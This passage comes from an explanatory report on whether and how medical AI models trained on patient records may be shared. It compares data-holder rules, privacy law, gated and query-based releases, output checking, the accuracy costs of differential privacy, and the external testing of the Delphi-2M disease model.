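The pause does not cover non-generative models, such as a ten-coefficient regression or a nearest-neighbour model. In its draft data policy, NIH (2025) classes estimates of genetic effects as summary results, which it suggests researchers typically should not have to control. Sharing a nearest-neighbour model, however, would break the ordinary ban on distributing data. Large models that only classify patients are harder to judge, because they may also memorise training data and NIH has not said whether they are derivatives.

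The National Institute of Mental Health (NIMH), part of NIH, has a more risk-based rule. It forbids users of its data archive to publish or distribute derived data that "could aid in the re-identification" of participants or their relatives. NIMH acknowledges that applying the rule may take judgement, and refers users with questions to their IRB or its help desk. Under this wording, a team could release a model if it could show that the model did not pose this risk, although users must still destroy data derivatives when a project closes.

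### PhysioNet and two British data holders

PhysioNet's *Guidelines for creating datasets and models from MIMIC* (2024) contains the rule described earlier, that users should share derived models only "under the same agreement as the source data". The guidelines cover "any derived datasets or models", generative or not, with no exception for small models or for models that pass a leakage test. Read literally, they apply even to a model's ten coefficients published in a journal article, though PhysioNet surely didn't intend that.

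PhysioNet's rule is broader than NIH's but does less damage to research. Anyone who qualifies for the records can also qualify for the model, and the guidelines do not call for destroying a model when a project ends, so a model trained on MIMIC-IV can remain available after its developers have moved on. The wording is also softer, since the guidelines describe what users "should" do. The signed agreement bans sharing access to the data, so PhysioNet might have to argue that a checkpoint gives such access before it could call a public release a breach.

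UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models*, an undated policy, separates the parts of a model. Researchers own the architecture, meaning the design of the model without its learned numbers, and can license it as they like. They also own the parameters but must return them to UK Biobank as "derived variables", which it can then offer to other approved researchers. They may give the trained model to third parties on reasonable terms unless it could do any of three things:

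- retrieve copies of participants' data, in whole or part
- generate "the equivalent (actual or synthetic) participant-level data"
- otherwise create a research environment comparable to using participants' data

If any of these is possible, UK Biobank treats sharing the model as equivalent to giving someone direct access to the data, which its contract forbids. Because the second test covers synthetic data, an EHR model that generates realistic records of invented volunteers appears to fail it even if the model has memorised no real volunteer's data. A model that only outputs a risk score could pass.

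The policy makes the researcher decide whether the model fails and does not require an outside test. This is a hard judgement for a team that wants to release its own work and may not know how to look for memorisation.

The policy is also hard to reconcile with the rules of UK Biobank's platform. UK Biobank's *Guidance on Data Downloads and Exemptions* forbids the download of individual-level data, including "any variables generated within the platform", and allows only summary results and other outputs without individual-level information. If model parameters count as such variables, they seem to be barred from leaving the platform, and a researcher could hardly give the trained model to a third party. The sensible reading is probably that a model can leave if it holds no individual-level information, but this again leaves open who checks that it doesn't.

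UK LLC does not make these distinctions in its secure environment. In December 2025, it let researchers ask to bring models in but did not let them take any out, "irrespective of the type of model or intended use of it". Its reason was that weights and parameters might contain sensitive details about participants. It encouraged researchers to share their code inside the environment instead.

By May 2026 UK LLC had also stopped researchers from bringing in trained or partly trained models. It now cites public concern about security, disclosure and "potentially unfair or biased research outcomes". UK LLC expects to broaden what researchers can bring in, but does not say the same about what they can take out. It still allows AI methods inside the environment, although adding them to an approved project requires ethics approval and, eventually, a new application.

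UK LLC bans the export of AI models but does not define the term. Researchers can export statistical results that pass its checks, and a table of ten coefficients appears to be such a result. But if a researcher described the same ten numbers as a machine-learning classifier, the ban might apply.

| Model | NIH genomic data | PhysioNet's MIMIC data | UK Biobank | UK LLC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-coefficient regression | Probably shareable as summary results | Covered if read literally | Shareable if it exposes nobody | Unclear whether it is an "AI model" |
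| Nearest-neighbour model with stored cases | Same limits as the data | Same agreement as the data | Not shareable | Stays inside |
| Large generative model | Approved collaborators only, then deleted | Same agreement as the data | Not shareable if it can generate participant-level data | Stays inside |
| Model trained on synthetic records from a generator | Unclear | Probably covered | Depends on what it can retrieve or generate | Stays inside if trained there |

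### What the law adds

European law comes closest to a test for each individual checkpoint. In July 2024, Hamburg's data protection authority argued that a large language model does not store personal data, because it holds statistical relations between fragments of words. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national authorities, adopted Opinion 28/2024 that December at the Irish authority's request. The Board concluded instead that a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous and that authorities must decide case by case whether it is.

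Under the opinion, a model is anonymous only if there is an insignificant likelihood that someone could extract personal data about people in the training set directly from the model, and an insignificant likelihood that someone could obtain such data through queries, on purpose or by accident. Authorities must consider all the means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. They can look at how the developer chose and prepared the data, whether it used techniques such as differential privacy, how well the model withstood known attacks, and who can access the model.

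Whether a model counts as anonymous depends partly on who can access it, so the same weights could be anonymous in a locked-down system but not on a public website. The developer also has to document that the risk of someone extracting personal data from the model is insignificant. A hospital that never tested its model would find this hard to show. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR does not apply to its later use.

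The opinion guides national authorities but does not bind the courts. Nine months later, the EU Court of Justice's ruling on the Spanish bank complicated it by making the status of pseudonymised data depend on what the recipient can reasonably find out. By the same reasoning, a checkpoint that leaks patient histories might be personal data for Northgate, which can match a generated history to a name, but not for a university that cannot, though the court did not discuss model weights. The European Health Data Space's access bodies will need to settle how to treat such checkpoints by 2029, when they have to start reviewing downloads.

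HIPAA does not mention model weights. If the university team trains on de-identified records, HIPAA generally does not cover the checkpoint, and the contract governs what the team may do with it. If Northgate trains a model on its full records, it must check whether the weights contain identifiable information before giving them to anyone with whom HIPAA would not let it share the records.

Neither of HIPAA's de-identification methods was designed for model checkpoints. Safe Harbor requires removing listed identifiers, such as telephone numbers, so it is a poor fit: Northgate cannot find and delete them among a checkpoint's 100 million parameters. Expert Determination works better because an expert can test what an anticipated recipient could extract from the checkpoint.

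Safe Harbor may also discourage hospitals from testing whether a model reveals patient data, because a hospital does not meet the standard if it has actual knowledge that the data could identify someone. If Northgate's staff prompted the model and it produced a patient's name and diagnosis, they would presumably have that knowledge. A hospital that never ran the test could more easily say it did not know.

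The US Justice Department's rule on countries of concern addresses models that can reveal their training data. It gives the example of a company that licenses a chatbot trained on bulk health data to covered persons. If the company knows or should know that users could extract the training data from the chatbot, the licence counts as prohibited data brokerage, even though nobody handed over a dataset. Whether the rule prohibits a licence like this therefore depends on what the particular model can reveal.

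### Privacy risk and promises

Even if a perfect test showed that the readmission model reveals nothing about Ruth or anyone else, the data holder might still object to its release, because people provided their data on certain terms. Participants in an NIH study may have agreed only to research on heart disease, and NIH requires users to respect such limits. If a team trained a general disease model on their records and posted it online, strangers could use it for purposes the participants never agreed to.

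Some of the British rules make more sense on this ground. UK Biobank's restriction on generating synthetic volunteers prevents people from doing much the same research without applying for access. UK LLC's concern about biased outcomes is also unrelated to whether a model has memorised someone. The dispute over Foresight's purpose was also largely about a promise.

This argument could rule out publishing almost anything, because every medical finding lets strangers benefit from participants' data for their own purposes. Yet nobody thinks that a paper linking smoking to cancer breaks a promise to the smokers in the study. A defender of restrictions therefore has to explain why a model is more like the records than like a finding. The best available answer comes from UK Biobank's third test, which is that a model is a substitute for the dataset if people can query it in almost the same way.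 A large EHR model might be a substitute in this sense, at least for some kinds of research, but a model with only ten coefficients is not.

Who made the promise also matters. UK Biobank's volunteers consented to research by approved researchers, but MIMIC-IV's patients were never asked, because the Boston hospital's IRB waived consent. For MIMIC-IV, the relevant promises are the users' agreement with PhysioNet and the sharing plan that the IRB approved. These are binding, but PhysioNet and the hospital could change the terms without contradicting anything they had told the patients.

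Some promises are reasons to release checkpoints. NIH tells users that "maximum public benefit" is the ultimate goal of distributing its data, and people who volunteer for a study presumably hope that others will build on it. In its comments on the draft data policy, the American Medical Informatics Association (AMIA) asked NIH to "explicitly enable reproducible and secure AI development".

Arguments about checkpoints often go wrong because one side is talking about risk and the other about promises.

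| Objection or reply | Effect on the privacy argument | Effect on the promise argument |
|---|---|---|
| Tests found almost no leakage | Weakens it for that model | None |
| Better attacks may come later | Strengthens it | None |
| The developer used differential privacy | Weakens it if ε is small | None |
| A regression is also derived from records | Shows that a rule for all models is too broad | Shows that the promise cannot cover everything derived from the data |
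| Nobody promised the patients anything | None | Weakens it, though contracts still bind users |
| Participants agreed to public release of models | The risk remains, but they have accepted it | Removes it, if they understood what they were agreeing to |
| Other scientists need the model to check a result | The benefit may outweigh a small risk | Supports asking the data holder to change its terms |

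A data holder should therefore state which reason its rule is based on, so that researchers know what could change it. NIH's three questions to the public were all about leakage and how to reduce it, so the agency should be willing to lift the pause for a generative model if its developers can show that the risk is low enough. It has not said what evidence would be sufficient. Better leakage tests might not be enough to change UK LLC's policy, because UK LLC also has to satisfy participants who object to how others might use the models.

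## How checkpoints are released to approved users

Once the first team knows which rules apply to its readmission model, it has to choose how to share the model. Letting other people download the checkpoint is permanent, because nobody can recall their copies.

| Form of release | What the user can do | What the holder still controls | Whether the holder can undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public download | Run, inspect, retrain and copy the model | Very little beyond the licence terms | No |
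| Gated release | The same, after approval | Who may download it from the official page | Only for people who have not downloaded it yet |
| Use inside a secure research environment | Run the model, and perhaps train it further, on data held there | Accounts, logs and exports | Yes, except for results already exported |
| Queries without the weights | Send in a patient's history and receive a prediction | Who may ask, how often, and how detailed the answers are | Yes, except for answers already sent |
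| Code only | Train a similar model, given suitable records | The records and the checkpoint | The code stays public, but no weights have left |

The table is ordered from most to least open access to the weights. This order does not reflect the number of users, since a query service could be open to everyone while a gated download has only 40 approved users.

Query access gives the holder the most control over a working model. Northgate could limit the number of queries, log them, and return "high risk" instead of an exact probability. The MedVAR tests suggest that withholding exact probabilities would help, because the scan generator's probabilities revealed more about its training data than its images did. But another hospital that wanted a prediction would have to send its own patient's history to Northgate, and Northgate would have to run the service for as long as anyone relied on it.

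A persistent user might also copy the model's behaviour by training a new model on its answers. In *How to Train Private Clinical Language Models*, Dufour and Duncan (2025) trained small models on the artificial notes and exact scores that their own larger models produced, and the small models performed about as well. An outside user who saw only "high risk" or "low risk" would find copying the model much harder.

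Hotchkiss, Squires and colleagues argue in *Perspectives & Recommendations on the Development of Safe AI* that models seldom need to leave a secure environment. Their British group held workshops with researchers, data owners and the public, and its report lists three reasons for exporting a model, with an alternative to each. A team that wants others to check its work can publish the model inside the environment, where reviewers can apply to use it. A team that wants to train the model on outside data can connect the environment to the one holding that data. When a model is ready for clinics, the environment's operator can host it and answer queries.

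These alternatives also have drawbacks. Publishing inside the environment means someone there decides who may check the work. Federation, which connects environments, keeps the records in place but "does not itself guarantee privacy" (*Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI*, 2026), because the finished model may still reveal something about them.

Participants in the public workshop supported keeping models inside a secure environment. Among them, 82% were happy for researchers to train AI on their data within such an environment, and 12% were happy for researchers to do so outside one. The percentages suggest that only about 17 people answered, so they are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks.

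### A gated release at Stanford

Stanford University has released 20 EHR models, according to Stanford HAI's *Advancing Responsible Healthcare AI with Longitudinal EHR Datasets* (2025). The university's Shah Lab posts them on Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. They include MOTOR, which estimates the time until a medical event, and CLMBR-T-base, which the lab trained on the coded records of about 2.57 million Stanford patients to predict the next code in a patient's history.

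Anyone can see the names of the files, but a user must log in and accept conditions before downloading them. For CLMBR-T-base, the Stanford Shah Lab requires users to:

- accept the EHRSHOT Credentialed Health Data License
- complete a course called "Data or Specimens Only Research" from CITI, which provides research ethics training, and supply a link that verifies the certificate
- agree not to use the model for experiments that harm human subjects

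The conditions for MOTOR are the same except that they do not specify which CITI course to take. The form for a related model, Stanford Shah Lab's *llama-base-4096-clmbr*, has fields for a name, email address, affiliation and certificate link. The user ticks one box to accept the licence and another to promise non-commercial use. The form has no field for a research plan or a university official's signature.

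The models were trained on the records of millions of patients, but their licence is named after EHRSHOT, a separate Stanford dataset of 6,739 patients. People who want the dataset must apply through a data portal, sign a data use agreement and a set of behaviour rules, and supply their training certificates. Stanford HAI considers it "not feasible" to share such data on platforms like Hugging Face. The university evidently regards the models as less sensitive than the records, but still too sensitive for open release.

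To protect patients' privacy, Stanford trained CLMBR-T-base only on de-identified records without clinical notes. Before the release, staff also read the text entries in the model's vocabulary to check that none identified a patient. The developers acknowledged that the model had no solid theoretical guarantee of privacy, which was one reason Stanford limited access to approved users.

### Who may share a fine-tuned copy

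If a hospital in Ohio downloads CLMBR-T-base and fine-tunes it (trains it further) on its own patients' records, the new checkpoint contains altered versions of Stanford's weights and may retain details from both hospitals' records. The conditions on the download pages do not mention fine-tuned versions.

Stanford's other terms are inconsistent. The description of another related model, Stanford Shah Lab's *gpt-base-2048-clmbr*, says users will probably want to tune it. It also lists the licence as CC BY-NC 4.0, which lets people adapt a work and share the result for non-commercial purposes if they give credit. Taken alone, this licence would let the Ohio hospital post its copy publicly, and the gate would then do little to restrict access.

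Users must also accept the EHRSHOT licence, and Stanford modelled its data licensing on PhysioNet's. The current PhysioNet licence, version 1.5.0, bans sharing access to "restricted data" and does not mention weights or fine-tuned models. Stanford's original agreement for the EHRSHOT dataset also prohibited derivative works, but that clause concerned the dataset. The Ohio hospital should ask Stanford before sharing its copy and, until Stanford answers, share it only with people who have passed the same access checks. It also needs to check what the new weights may reveal from its own patients' records.

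PhysioNet has offered models under controlled access since at least 2023, when Azizi, Freyberg and colleagues released *Medical AI Research Foundations*, a collection of medical models, there. Users who already have PhysioNet credentials can avoid a second set of identity checks, a practical advantage over a separate access system run by each laboratory.

### What a gate can and cannot stop

Requiring approval keeps out casual visitors, automated downloads and companies that respect a non-commercial licence. It also gives the checkpoint's holder a list of users to warn if someone discovers a leak, and an agreement it can enforce if a user breaks the rules. The training requirement ensures that users have at least been told about the duties they are accepting.

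After the download, the holder depends on the user's honesty. The gpt-base file is about 470 megabytes, so a user can send a copy to a colleague in minutes. If Stanford then withdrew the user's access to the page, both copies would remain. Access controls also cannot stop approved users from testing the model for traces of patient data. A holder could follow AI-READI's watermarking idea by giving each user a slightly different checkpoint, but this would not recover a leaked copy.

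Releasing checkpoints only to approved users seems proportionate for a model that behaves like Stibbe and colleagues' EHR model, which retained only weak traces of individuals. I would not rely on this restriction for a model like those trained on Yale's notes, because a single careless user could permanently expose long passages of patients' records.

### Checking a model before it leaves

The holder cannot recall a checkpoint once a user has downloaded it, so most of the protection has to come before release. Much of the published guidance on checking models comes from Britain, where staff at secure environments already check tables and graphs.

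Staff who check research outputs cannot simply apply the same methods to model weights. DARE UK's *GRAIMatter* explains that even a simple AI model is usually too big for a person to view easily, and that nobody can tell by looking at a model whether it would disclose personal data. It summarises the 2022 GRAIMatter project, which made recommendations for what to do before a project begins, during work inside the secure research environment, and when the model is released. In 2023, the SACRO project developed partly automated checks for research outputs. A related tool, SACRO-ML, simulates attacks on trained models.

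Some of the same researchers then produced the RELEASE-AI framework. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) divides a project into six phases: design, governance, development, evaluation, disclosure control and release. Each of the framework's 28 practical statements assigns a task to a role, such as the researcher or the environment's operator, and ranks it as something they must, should or could do. The framework also sorts projects into tiers by how likely an attack is and how severe the resulting leak would be.

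An earlier poster on the framework, *Practical guide to Artificial Intelligence risks and mitigations for Trusted Research Environments* (2025), tells staff to group models by output type, regardless of algorithm. The poster gives two options for models that store training cases, such as nearest-neighbour models: the team can anonymise the training data and remove stored cases where possible, or the environment can let trusted users query the model without receiving it. For many other models, staff can estimate the risk only by simulating attacks.

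### One model, six phases

Suppose the university team had trained its readmission model inside Northgate's secure environment and now wanted to post the checkpoint publicly. An output checker might apply the framework as follows (the details and numbers are invented).

1. **Design.** The team states at the start that it wants to release the model, and avoids methods that store patients' records.
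2. **Governance.** Northgate confirms that its permissions for the data allow a public release.
3. **Development.** The team keeps some patients out of training so that the checker can later compare them with the training patients. It also documents its code.
4. **Evaluation.** The team reports accuracy for both groups. A large gap would suggest that the model has overfitted.
5. **Disclosure control.** The checker runs a membership inference test on 5,000 training patients and 5,000 held-out patients, at a threshold that wrongly flags 1% of the held-out group.
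6. **Release.** Northgate chooses a form of release and a licence that suit the results.

In the fifth phase, the test flags 58 training patients and 50 held-out ones. The checker finds that the whole difference comes from patients with a rare blood disorder, of whom there are 60 in each group. The test flags nine of these patients in the training group and one in the held-out group, along with 49 other patients in each. A checker in a hurry might look only at the totals and approve the model, since a difference of eight could easily be chance.

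The checker should repeat the test on new patients, because anyone who examines enough small groups will eventually find a difference by chance. If the difference appears again, the tier depends on the planned release. An attack is much more likely on a public checkpoint than on a model that 30 approved users can only query. The severity depends on whether an attacker would learn only that someone had been to Northgate or also their diagnosis. The team could remove the 60 patients and retrain, but the model would then be worse for people with the disorder.

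A framework can assign these tasks without specifying how much leakage is acceptable. In Hotchkiss and colleagues' workshops, data owners felt they lacked the expertise to assess AI projects and relied on the environment's staff to guide them. They also thought simulated attacks gave enough assurance for release. That seems too trusting, since a simulation covers only the attacks someone thought to try. Most researchers did not know what risks their models posed, which is a good reason to start the process in the design phase.

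HIC's *Disclosure control of AI/ML models*, guidance from a secure environment in Dundee, warns that requests to release models often involve several teams and are likely to take longer than usual. HIC may ask researchers to complete a triage form at the start. Even moving a model between two projects inside its environment counts as one export and one import.

UK LLC cites the group behind the workshops as a source of best practice but does not let researchers export any AI model. Hotchkiss and colleagues would allow export when a researcher needs it, provided the researcher uses privacy-preserving techniques and the environment tests the model.

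### Differential privacy

Teams can check a trained model for leaks by simulating attacks. Training with differential privacy limits leaks in advance, even from attacks that outsiders have not yet invented. Differential privacy is a property of the training process, so nobody can establish it by examining a finished checkpoint.

Let D be a set of patients' records and D′ the same set without one patient. The training procedure M includes some randomness, so it could produce many different checkpoints from the same records. Let S be any collection of those possible checkpoints. The procedure is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair of datasets and every S,

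Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ.

The inequality is the e^ε limit described earlier with a small allowance, δ, added. It must also hold with D and D′ swapped. Developers often call ε the privacy budget.

With δ = 0, the formula means that seeing the checkpoint can multiply the odds an outsider gives to Ruth being in the training data by at most e^ε. An outsider who starts at 50% confidence has odds of 1 to 1. If ε is 1, those odds rise to at most 2.72 to 1, which is 73% confidence (2.72 ÷ 3.72). If ε is 8, they can reach 2,981 to 1.

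| ε | Highest confidence, starting from 50% | Highest confidence, starting from 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 73% | 2.7% |
| 2 | 88% | 6.9% |
| 6 | 99.8% | 80% |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 99.6% |

These are upper limits, and they apply even if the outsider knows every other patient's record. A real attack may be much less successful. But at ε = 8, the limit is close to certainty even for someone who began with a 1% suspicion.

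The δ allows for rare failures and has to be very small. A procedure that published each patient's full record with probability δ would satisfy the definition with ε = 0. With 100,000 patients and δ = 0.00001, it would expose one patient on average. Developers therefore try to keep δ well below one divided by the number of patients.

The guarantee also depends on what counts as "one patient". Many teams protect single records, so that D and D′ differ by one scan or one note. If Ruth has 20 heart tracings in the data and each has a guarantee of ε = 1, the limit for all 20 together can be as high as ε = 20, which is practically no limit. A team can also protect a whole hospital's participation, though *Heterogeneity and Subgrouping in Modern Statistics and AI* notes that this typically reduces accuracy more.

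### Why rare patients lose the most accuracy

The usual method is DP-SGD. In ordinary training, each record shifts the weights towards values that predict it better. DP-SGD calculates each record's shift separately, shrinks any shift above a set limit, adds the shifts together and then adds random noise. Calculating the shifts separately increased training time from 486 to 2,012 seconds in *A Comparative Benchmark of Federated Learning Strategies for Mortality Prediction* (2025).

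Suppose each patient's record can shift the model's weights by at most 1, and the noise is typically about 50. If the records of 10,000 patients with diabetes all shift the weights in the same direction, the combined shift can reach 10,000, which is far larger than the noise. The records of twenty patients with a rare disease can shift the weights by at most 20, too little to stand out from the noise.

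Memorisation is hard to avoid when a model learns about a disease from only three patients, because it has to depend heavily on those three. *Memorisation bias in medical AI* (Knolle, Menten and colleagues, 2026) cites theoretical work suggesting that models need some memorisation to perform as well as possible on uncommon cases, and evidence that people from underrepresented groups face a disproportionate share of the privacy risk. Limiting memorisation to protect privacy may therefore reduce accuracy most for the patients who most need the protection.

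### What private training has cost so far

*The pretraining domain outweighs the training objective in setting the privacy-utility trade-off* (Tayebi Arasteh, Farajiamiri and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test on scans. The test compared several starting points for models trained to detect five findings on chest X-rays, using 591,884 images from five datasets. The table gives the average AUROC for three of the starting points.

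| Starting point | No privacy | ε up to 9 | ε up to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on ordinary photographs | 0.846 | 0.726 | 0.668 |
| Model trained on other chest X-rays | 0.871 | 0.830 | 0.821 |
| Model trained on other chest X-rays with differential privacy | 0.844 | 0.779 | 0.772 |

A model first trained on other chest X-rays has less to learn from the noisy training, so it loses much less accuracy. But those X-rays came from MIMIC-CXR patients, and the second row gives them no formal protection. The third row extends protection to them, at ε = 7.93, and lowers accuracy by about another five points. All the guarantees cover single images, so protection is weaker for someone with several X-rays in the data.

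Performance fell more on smaller datasets. For models first trained on photographs, AUROC at the strictest setting fell from 0.885 to 0.594 on a dataset with 12,000 training images, and from 0.882 to 0.749 on a much larger Spanish collection. For models first trained on X-rays, training only a small set of added weights roughly halved the drop on the two datasets where the team tried it, because the noise affects fewer weights.

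The results for small groups are less clear than the theory suggests. With the X-ray starting point, the strictest privacy setting reduced AUROC by 5.9 points in the worst-performing age or sex group, compared with 5.1 points overall. With the photograph starting point, the two losses were almost equal. Patients aged 70 and over usually had the lowest scores. But these groups are broad, and a result for everyone over 70 is weak evidence about people with a disease that affects one person in 50,000.

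Results have been worse for clinical notes. Dufour and Duncan trained models to assign diagnosis codes to discharge summaries from MIMIC-III and measured F1, a score from 0 to 1 that falls if a model misses codes or assigns wrong ones. The score was 0.52 without differential privacy, while the best private method reached 0.33 at ε = 6 and 0.26 at ε = 2. Scores generally fell for less common codes, but the study covered only the 50 most frequent diagnoses, and even the tenth most frequent appeared in more than 5,000 notes. The study therefore cannot show how private training affects a diagnosis that appears in only 20 notes.

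*Differential privacy for medical deep learning* (2025), a review of 74 studies, found a similar pattern. Accuracy often dropped sharply near ε = 1, and some models failed to train at all, while several studies still got clinically acceptable results near ε = 10. Accuracy held up better on chest X-rays and CT scans than on microscope slides, skin images and speech recordings, largely because the datasets for the last three were smaller or more varied. The review also found that developers rarely made fairness between groups a central aim of training, so the expectation of harm to people with rare conditions is based more on how the method works than on direct measurements.

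### Large budgets and small leaks

Developers often choose privacy budgets (ε) that preserve accuracy. *SurvDiff* (2025), a method for generating artificial patient data, uses ε = 8 and describes this as typical. *A Robust Framework for Secure Cardiovascular Risk Prediction* (2026) reports ε of about 13.4 and calls it a "utility-prioritized" choice. The review of 74 studies describes guarantees near ε = 10 as strong, which is hard to reconcile with a limit of 99.995%.

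Large privacy budgets can still be useful in practice. In Dufour and Duncan's tests, a membership attack scored about 0.57 against the ordinary model and about 0.5, or chance, against every private model, including those at ε = 6. The attack was fairly simple and did not work very well even against the ordinary model, so the result is only modest evidence of protection to weigh against a large loss of model accuracy.

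Knolle and colleagues provide better evidence, from a study of a different harm. They tested whether a model makes different predictions for patients whose earlier records were in its training data. For each dataset, they trained 200 models, each on a random half of the patients. They then compared predictions on each patient's later records between models trained with and without that patient's earlier records.

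Some predictions changed substantially, and models that had learned from a patient's earlier records were more likely to miss a new condition when that patient returned. The number of missed diagnoses was modest, and the researchers simulated how the models would be used instead of observing them in a clinic. But restricting access to the models or keeping them in a secure environment would not prevent this harm, because it arises when a hospital uses its own model on returning patients.

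Protecting single records at ε = 1 reduced the effect but did not eliminate it. Protecting whole patients worked far better. On one collection of heart tracings, the team found no affected later records at ε = 1, 10 or 100, and only two at ε = 1,000, a privacy budget that gives essentially no formal guarantee. At ε = 1,000, the team still detected memorisation when it tested the models on the old tracings. To protect whole patients, the team kept only the latest tracing from each, so some of the lost accuracy came from having less data.

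A hospital should report its privacy budget (ε), the unit it protects, the results of attack tests and the model's accuracy for small groups. Good test results may justify a gated release even if ε is large, but the hospital should not present them as a mathematical guarantee that nobody can tell who was in the data.

Northgate could also release two versions of the readmission model. Anyone could download a version with a strict patient-level privacy guarantee, while approved users could work with the more accurate version in Northgate's secure environment. Outside hospitals could try the public version on their own patients, though it might work poorly for those with rare diseases. The second team could download the public version immediately, but it would not be the model that produced the paper's results.

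## Testing published results when data and models are restricted

The second team asked for the readmission model because it doubted one of the published results, and what it needs depends on why it doubts that result. Suppose the paper reports an AUROC of 0.80. The second team may suspect a mistake, for example that the first team gave the model billing codes that Northgate's clerks enter only after discharge. Or it may accept the figure for Northgate but doubt that the model would do as well at another hospital.

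### Reproduction and replication

Reproduction means rerunning the same analysis on the same data, and replication means testing the same claim on new data. Reproduction is the right test for the first doubt, but an exact rerun would repeat the mistake and give 0.80 again. With the code and the records, the second team can see what went into the model, remove the late billing codes and repeat the analysis.

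Replication could miss a model's reliance on billing codes that were entered late. Another hospital's old records also contain late codes, so the model might score 0.80 there and still fail on a current patient whose codes nobody has entered yet. Replication is better at showing whether a model has learned about illness in general or about one hospital's practices.

Reanalysing the same data can take years. Charpignon, Celi and colleagues (2024), in *Diversity and inclusion*, give the example of right heart catheterisation, in which doctors pass a tube into the heart to take measurements. Repeated analyses of a 1996 dataset gave conflicting answers about the procedure's effect. It took several teams of biostatisticians to resolve the conflict, which they could not have done if the first team had kept the data to itself.

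US policy documents use these words differently. NIH's *Leading in Gold Standard Science* (2025), a plan for carrying out a presidential order on research standards, nearly reverses the usage above. It defines reproducibility as independent researchers confirming or refuting a hypothesis "through multiple methods", and replicability as getting the same result with the same methods and conditions. A team that promises NIH "reproducible" research has therefore not necessarily promised to let anyone rerun its code.

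### What an outsider can check

| What the outsider has | What they can check | What they still cannot tell |
|---|---|---|
| Paper only | Whether the method makes sense and the figures agree with each other | Whether the team did what it described |
| Paper and code | Whether the programs match the description, and whether the method works on other records | Whether the programs produce the published figures |
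| Paper, code and data | Whether retraining gives similar accuracy, and whether the result survives other reasonable choices | How the original model treats a particular patient |
| Paper and checkpoint | Whether this model predicts well for new patients | Whether the original figures were correct |
| Everything | All of the above, including whether the original model produces the published figures | Whether using the model improves care, which takes a trial |

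The fourth row matters most when a data holder cannot release patients' records, because a checkpoint usually runs without them. The hospital in Ohio could test the checkpoint without any Northgate records by entering the histories of 5,000 of its own past patients, each up to the day of discharge, and comparing the predictions with what happened next.

Suppose the model's average prediction is 12%, which implies that 600 of the 5,000 will return, but 900 do. The AUROC might still be 0.78, close to the published figure, because AUROC measures only the ranking. The Ohio hospital would have learned that the model ranks its patients well but underestimates their risk by a third, which it could not have learned from the paper.

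A bad result is harder to interpret because the original figure may have been wrong, the Ohio hospital's patients may differ from Northgate's, or the two hospitals may use the same codes differently. Without the training data, the Ohio hospital cannot tell which explanation is right. It also cannot check whether any of its test patients were in that data, so it should choose people whom Northgate is unlikely to have treated.

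### Delphi-2M in Denmark

Delphi-2M is an EHR model that predicts more than 1,000 diseases from a person's earlier diagnoses, sex, body mass index, smoking and drinking. Shmatko, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Learning the natural history of human disease with generative transformers*, trained it on the records of 402,799 UK Biobank participants. For each disease, the model gives a daily rate λ, from which a user can calculate the probability of a diagnosis within a year:

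1 − e^(−365.25λ).

A rate of 0.0003 per day gives about 10%. Anyone with the checkpoint could therefore test the accuracy of both the risks and their ranking.

The team tested the model, with its weights unchanged, on 1.93 million people in Denmark who were aged 50 to 80 on 1 January 2016. They entered each person's diagnoses up to that date, skipped a year, and compared the model's predictions with the diagnoses doctors recorded in 2017. The AUROC averaged 0.67 across diseases, compared with 0.69 in a similar test on UK Biobank participants. The paper also reports an average of about 0.76, but that is for predicting each person's next diagnosis, which may come only weeks after an obvious clue.

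The small drop is good evidence that much of what the model learned holds outside UK Biobank. Its cause is less clear. The Danish data had no information on weight, smoking or drinking, and the team had to convert older diagnoses from an earlier coding system. The British comparison also had an advantage, because at least 370,000 of its 471,057 participants had earlier records in the training data, while none of the Danes did.

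The Danish test also helps with a weakness the developers found in their model. UK Biobank combines hospital records, GP records and participants' own reports, but does not have every source for every person. Delphi-2M learned to use these gaps in its predictions. For diseases that appear only in hospital records, it predicted rates about ten times higher, on average, for people who already had some other hospital record. Some of that difference reflects real illness, and some reflects how UK Biobank assembled its data. Both improve the model's measured accuracy in a test within UK Biobank, so outsiders have good reason to test it on records assembled in another way.

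### Who can obtain Delphi-2M

The developers ran the Danish test themselves, with co-authors at Statistics Denmark and the University of Copenhagen. To repeat it, an independent group would first need the checkpoint. Borfitz (2025), who interviewed Tomas Fitzgerald, one of the developers, reports in *GPT Model Could Serve as ‘Early Warning System’ of Disease Risk* that researchers can get the weights through UK Biobank's data access procedures. On their code page, Shmatko and colleagues also tell researchers to apply to UK Biobank for the full model. The closure of UK Biobank's platform in April 2026 presumably delayed applicants.

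To repeat the Danish test, a critic would also need approval from the Danish authorities and permission to move the weights to the registers. Reproduction is simpler because it needs only UK Biobank's data and the public code. Training the original model took one hour on a single graphics processor, so access is a much bigger obstacle than computing power.

The privacy case for restricting this checkpoint looks fairly weak. Fitzgerald told Borfitz that it was "difficult to imagine" anyone identifying participants. At four bytes per parameter, the model's 2.2 million parameters amount to about 22 bytes per training participant, compared with 870 for Stibbe and colleagues' model. The developers also found that the histories it generates are no more similar to training participants' histories than held-out participants' histories are. None of this rules out a leak affecting a few people. But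 even a perfect test result might not allow the model's release, because UK Biobank's policy also restricts models that can generate synthetic participants, and Delphi-2M was built to generate health histories.

The public can download the code and a small set of synthetic records that the model generated. Duarte, Bhawsar and colleagues (2026), in *Engineering FAIR Privacy-preserving Applications that Learn Histories of Disease*, tested how far these go. They trained a version of the model on 7,144 synthetic patients and turned it into an app that runs in a web browser, so users' medical histories never leave their own computers. The app draws a random number u between 0 and 1 for each disease and calculates a waiting time,

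t = −ln(u) ÷ λ.

With λ at 0.0003 and u at 0.5, this is about 2,310 days, or just over six years. The app adds whichever event comes first to the history and repeats until the simulated person dies or reaches 85.

Duarte and colleagues needed no help from the developers, so their work was a real test of the code and its documentation, but not of the published accuracy. They acknowledge that their version does not match the full model. The developers say that the demonstration data and model are only for testing code and advise against using them for any research. Someone who tries the app could easily mistake it for the model in the *Nature* paper.

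### A Stanford model in Toronto and Boston

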